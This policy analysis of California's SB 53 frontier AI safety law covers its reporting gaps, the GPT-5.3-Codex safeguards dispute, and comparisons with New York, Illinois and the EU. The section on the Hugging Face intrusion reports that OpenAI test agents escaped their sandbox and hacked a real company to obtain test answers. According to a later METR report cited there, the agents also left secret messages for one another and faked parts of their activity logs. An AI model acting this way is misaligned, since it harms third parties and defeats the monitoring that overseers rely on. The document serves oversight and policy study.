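A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The law doesn't require the report to name the exact snapshot that the company tested, so an outsider may be unable to match the results to the model in use.

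SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides when a modification is large enough to require a report. Each company therefore sets its own threshold, but must then comply with it.

It is also unclear whether a change outside the weights can modify a "model". The law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs. That definition might cover a system prompt and tools. But the law defines a frontier model by how much computing went into training it, which suggests that the model is the weights. The table gives rough judgements for a model that meets the computing threshold.

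| Change | Does SB 53 require a new report? |
|---|---|
| The company releases a new, more capable model | Yes |
| It retrains an existing model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025 | Depends on the company's own definition |
| It gives the same weights new tools or much more computing per answer | Unclear, even if the model becomes more dangerous |
| It loosens a filter for biological weapons | Unclear, but the change may breach the framework |
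| It cuts computing per answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 | Almost certainly not |
| It adds a political instruction to the system prompt | Almost certainly not |

The most worrying gap is that SB 53 doesn't clearly require a company to count new tools or extra computing power as a substantial modification, though a careful company would. A model that can't do much harm in a chat window may be able to do a lot more once it can run code for hours, even though its weights are the same.

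### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI was accused of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which meant OpenAI was treating it as capable of enabling significant cyber harm.

OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards are supposed to prevent the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

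OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed the safeguards. In the system card it published with the model, it said they were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning. OpenAI had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that the model lacked this autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

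Critics disputed both OpenAI's reading of the documents and its evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

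OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published the interpretation in the same document that announced the model's risk rating. The model could be released without the extra safeguards only if that interpretation was right. If the interpretation changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

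If a framework is ambiguous, a court would have to decide whether to read it for or against the company. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would count against OpenAI. But they are also reluctant to penalise anyone under a rule that didn't give fair warning, and SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies when the defendant wrote the rule. Letting a company escape a penalty because it drafted its framework poorly would be odd, but the attorney general would still have to prove that OpenAI had failed to comply with the text.

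The good-faith exception covers only statements. It could protect OpenAI's announcement that it had followed its framework, if OpenAI's reading of the framework was reasonable, but it wouldn't protect the release itself.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any finding since. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

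OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by stating in its published framework, before the release, that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Outsiders might have criticised the rule as too weak, but they couldn't have accused OpenAI of breaking it.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of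 Cybersecurity* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily on 21 July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53 (Mission Local).

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
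- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The other kind occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be harmed, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

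Nobody died or was injured, so whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion depended mainly on whether it fell under the deception category, which officials paid little attention to in public. The background paper described reportable incidents as those that caused death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also listed the thresholds without mentioning deception, and Snow didn't correct her when replying, according to the automatic transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

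In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of the category's conditions. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but noted that it was not yet known whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. They considered the condition about testing arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported instead that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

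Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk. The intrusion caused limited financial damage and fell far short of an attack that kills dozens of people. There is a reasonable argument that the condition was met, because SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But doing these things once, with little damage, doesn't prove that a catastrophe had become much more likely.

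In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These facts make the deception condition look much easier to meet. The Office of Emergency Services nevertheless told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Its conclusion is defensible because of the condition on catastrophic risk, but a fuller explanation would have helped other companies decide what to report.

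A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. The form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state must keep individual reports out of public-records requests, and the annual summaries it will publish from 2027 won't name the companies. The METR investigation produced far more detail, but OpenAI controlled its scope. The investigators examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

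State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September he was criticising Governor Newsom's veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that opponents had been wrong to dismiss such risks as science fiction. The first claim is hard to test because the bill never took effect, but its audits would at least have given outsiders a regular reason to examine OpenAI's controls. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

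OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Constantin, 2026). Arnold and Llerena recommend that companies report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed security, even when no harm follows. They point out that officials often need the information in such a report to tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk.

### What California did instead

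California's attorney general didn't need an incident report to investigate OpenAI. His office subpoenaed the company on 1 October as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in November.

Bonta's reported claims against OpenAI, public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), may suit his aims better than SB 53 does. He is seeking only $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), but he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments. SB 53's enforcement section provides for penalties and doesn't mention such orders. Associated Press reported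 that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he is challenging.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Even if true, that isn't a complete defence, since the state can sue one company first. But the case will show more about how older laws apply to unsafe testing than about whether anyone can enforce a safety framework.

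### New York, Illinois and the European Union

After amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does,. A shorter deadline would therefore not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable.

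The European Union's AI Act is broader. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

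A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
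|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Changes to a model | New report if "substantially modified" | Much the same as California | Signatories update their risk report if a change materially undermines it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
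| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office overseeing reports | European Commission |
| Known penalties by late November 2026 | None | Not yet in force | None |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million.

The Code covers model changes more thoroughly than SB 53 does, filling much of the gap left by the California law's term "substantially modified." Changes that can require a new assessment include further training, access to new tools and more computing power when the model is in use. If a deliberate change undermines the company's earlier case for safety, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A small edit to a prompt would still rarely require a new assessment, because the edit would have to affect a systemic risk.

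But the Code's list of those risks includes harmful manipulation, meaning attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. OpenAI dropped a similar subject from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. A signatory that secretly tuned a popular chatbot to shift an election could therefore face questions under the Code that it wouldn't face under SB 53. One slanted answer about the minimum wage probably wouldn't be serious enough to count as harmful manipulation under the Code.

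The Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, normally within five days. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fits that description far more easily than California's. The Act largely excludes research and testing before release, which complicates its application to the unreleased model involved, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public.

Under the European system, companies send their detailed risk reports to the Commission's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may learn less than regulators do. California requires less analysis but makes companies publish more of what they write.

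Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such an auditor could have privately asked OpenAI which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed and seen the evidence on the model's autonomy. The annual audits begin in 2028, and we won't know how strict they are until then.

SB 53 still has no audit requirement, but California has begun to require audits for one kind of AI product. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that a law Newsom signed in September 2026 requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots.

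### Whether these laws reward vague promises

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. For example, one company might promise not to release a dangerous model until its monitoring catches 95% of planted attempts at sabotage, while another promises to use "safeguards we consider appropriate". If the first company releases the model when its monitoring catches only 90%, it violates SB 53. The second could release a similar model with much weaker monitoring without committing the same violation.

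Some events in 2026 are consistent with this concern, though their timing alone doesn't show that SB 53 caused them. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, and in May OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance. KQED reported a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. But Anthropic gave other reasons for its decision, competition could explain most of these retreats, and some companies weakened their promises before the law existed.

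SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, but this only slightly limits how vague the framework can be. The second company would have to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses its assessments to choose safeguards. If it left a subject out, the attorney general could argue that it hadn't published a compliant document, a violation that carries the same maximum penalty. But the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk or a minimum score on any test.

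Bans on false statements help most when a company makes definite claims. If the second company announced that its safeguards had stopped 95% of attacks when they had stopped only 60%, it could be liable even though its framework promised no particular figure. A case would be much harder to prove if the company had only called its safeguards "robust".

Audits may be the strongest answer, because an auditor can ask what "appropriate" meant in practice and whether anybody checked. They work less well if the auditor may only compare the company's conduct with its framework, because the auditor could then truthfully report that the second company had used safeguards it considered appropriate. The auditor needs a standard from outside the framework, or at least permission to criticise the framework.

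A similar problem affects risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to look less carefully for risks if it must report what it finds but its assessment doesn't have to meet minimum requirements.

There is still a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of tests written into law in 2023 would probably now include some that no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Even a vague framework is public, so customers and journalists can compare it with a competitor's.

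*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, supports this general approach but treats verification as essential. Companies design their own risk practices because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. According to the report, the choices California still has to make include how detailed frameworks should be and how to handle information about incidents. It also says the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

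California has so far relied more on trusting companies than on verifying their compliance. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When she asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports, Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident hadn't met the threshold. Without writing the frameworks itself, the state could require each one to state what evidence would show a breach and how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified. It could then have an independent auditor check a sample of those decisions every year.
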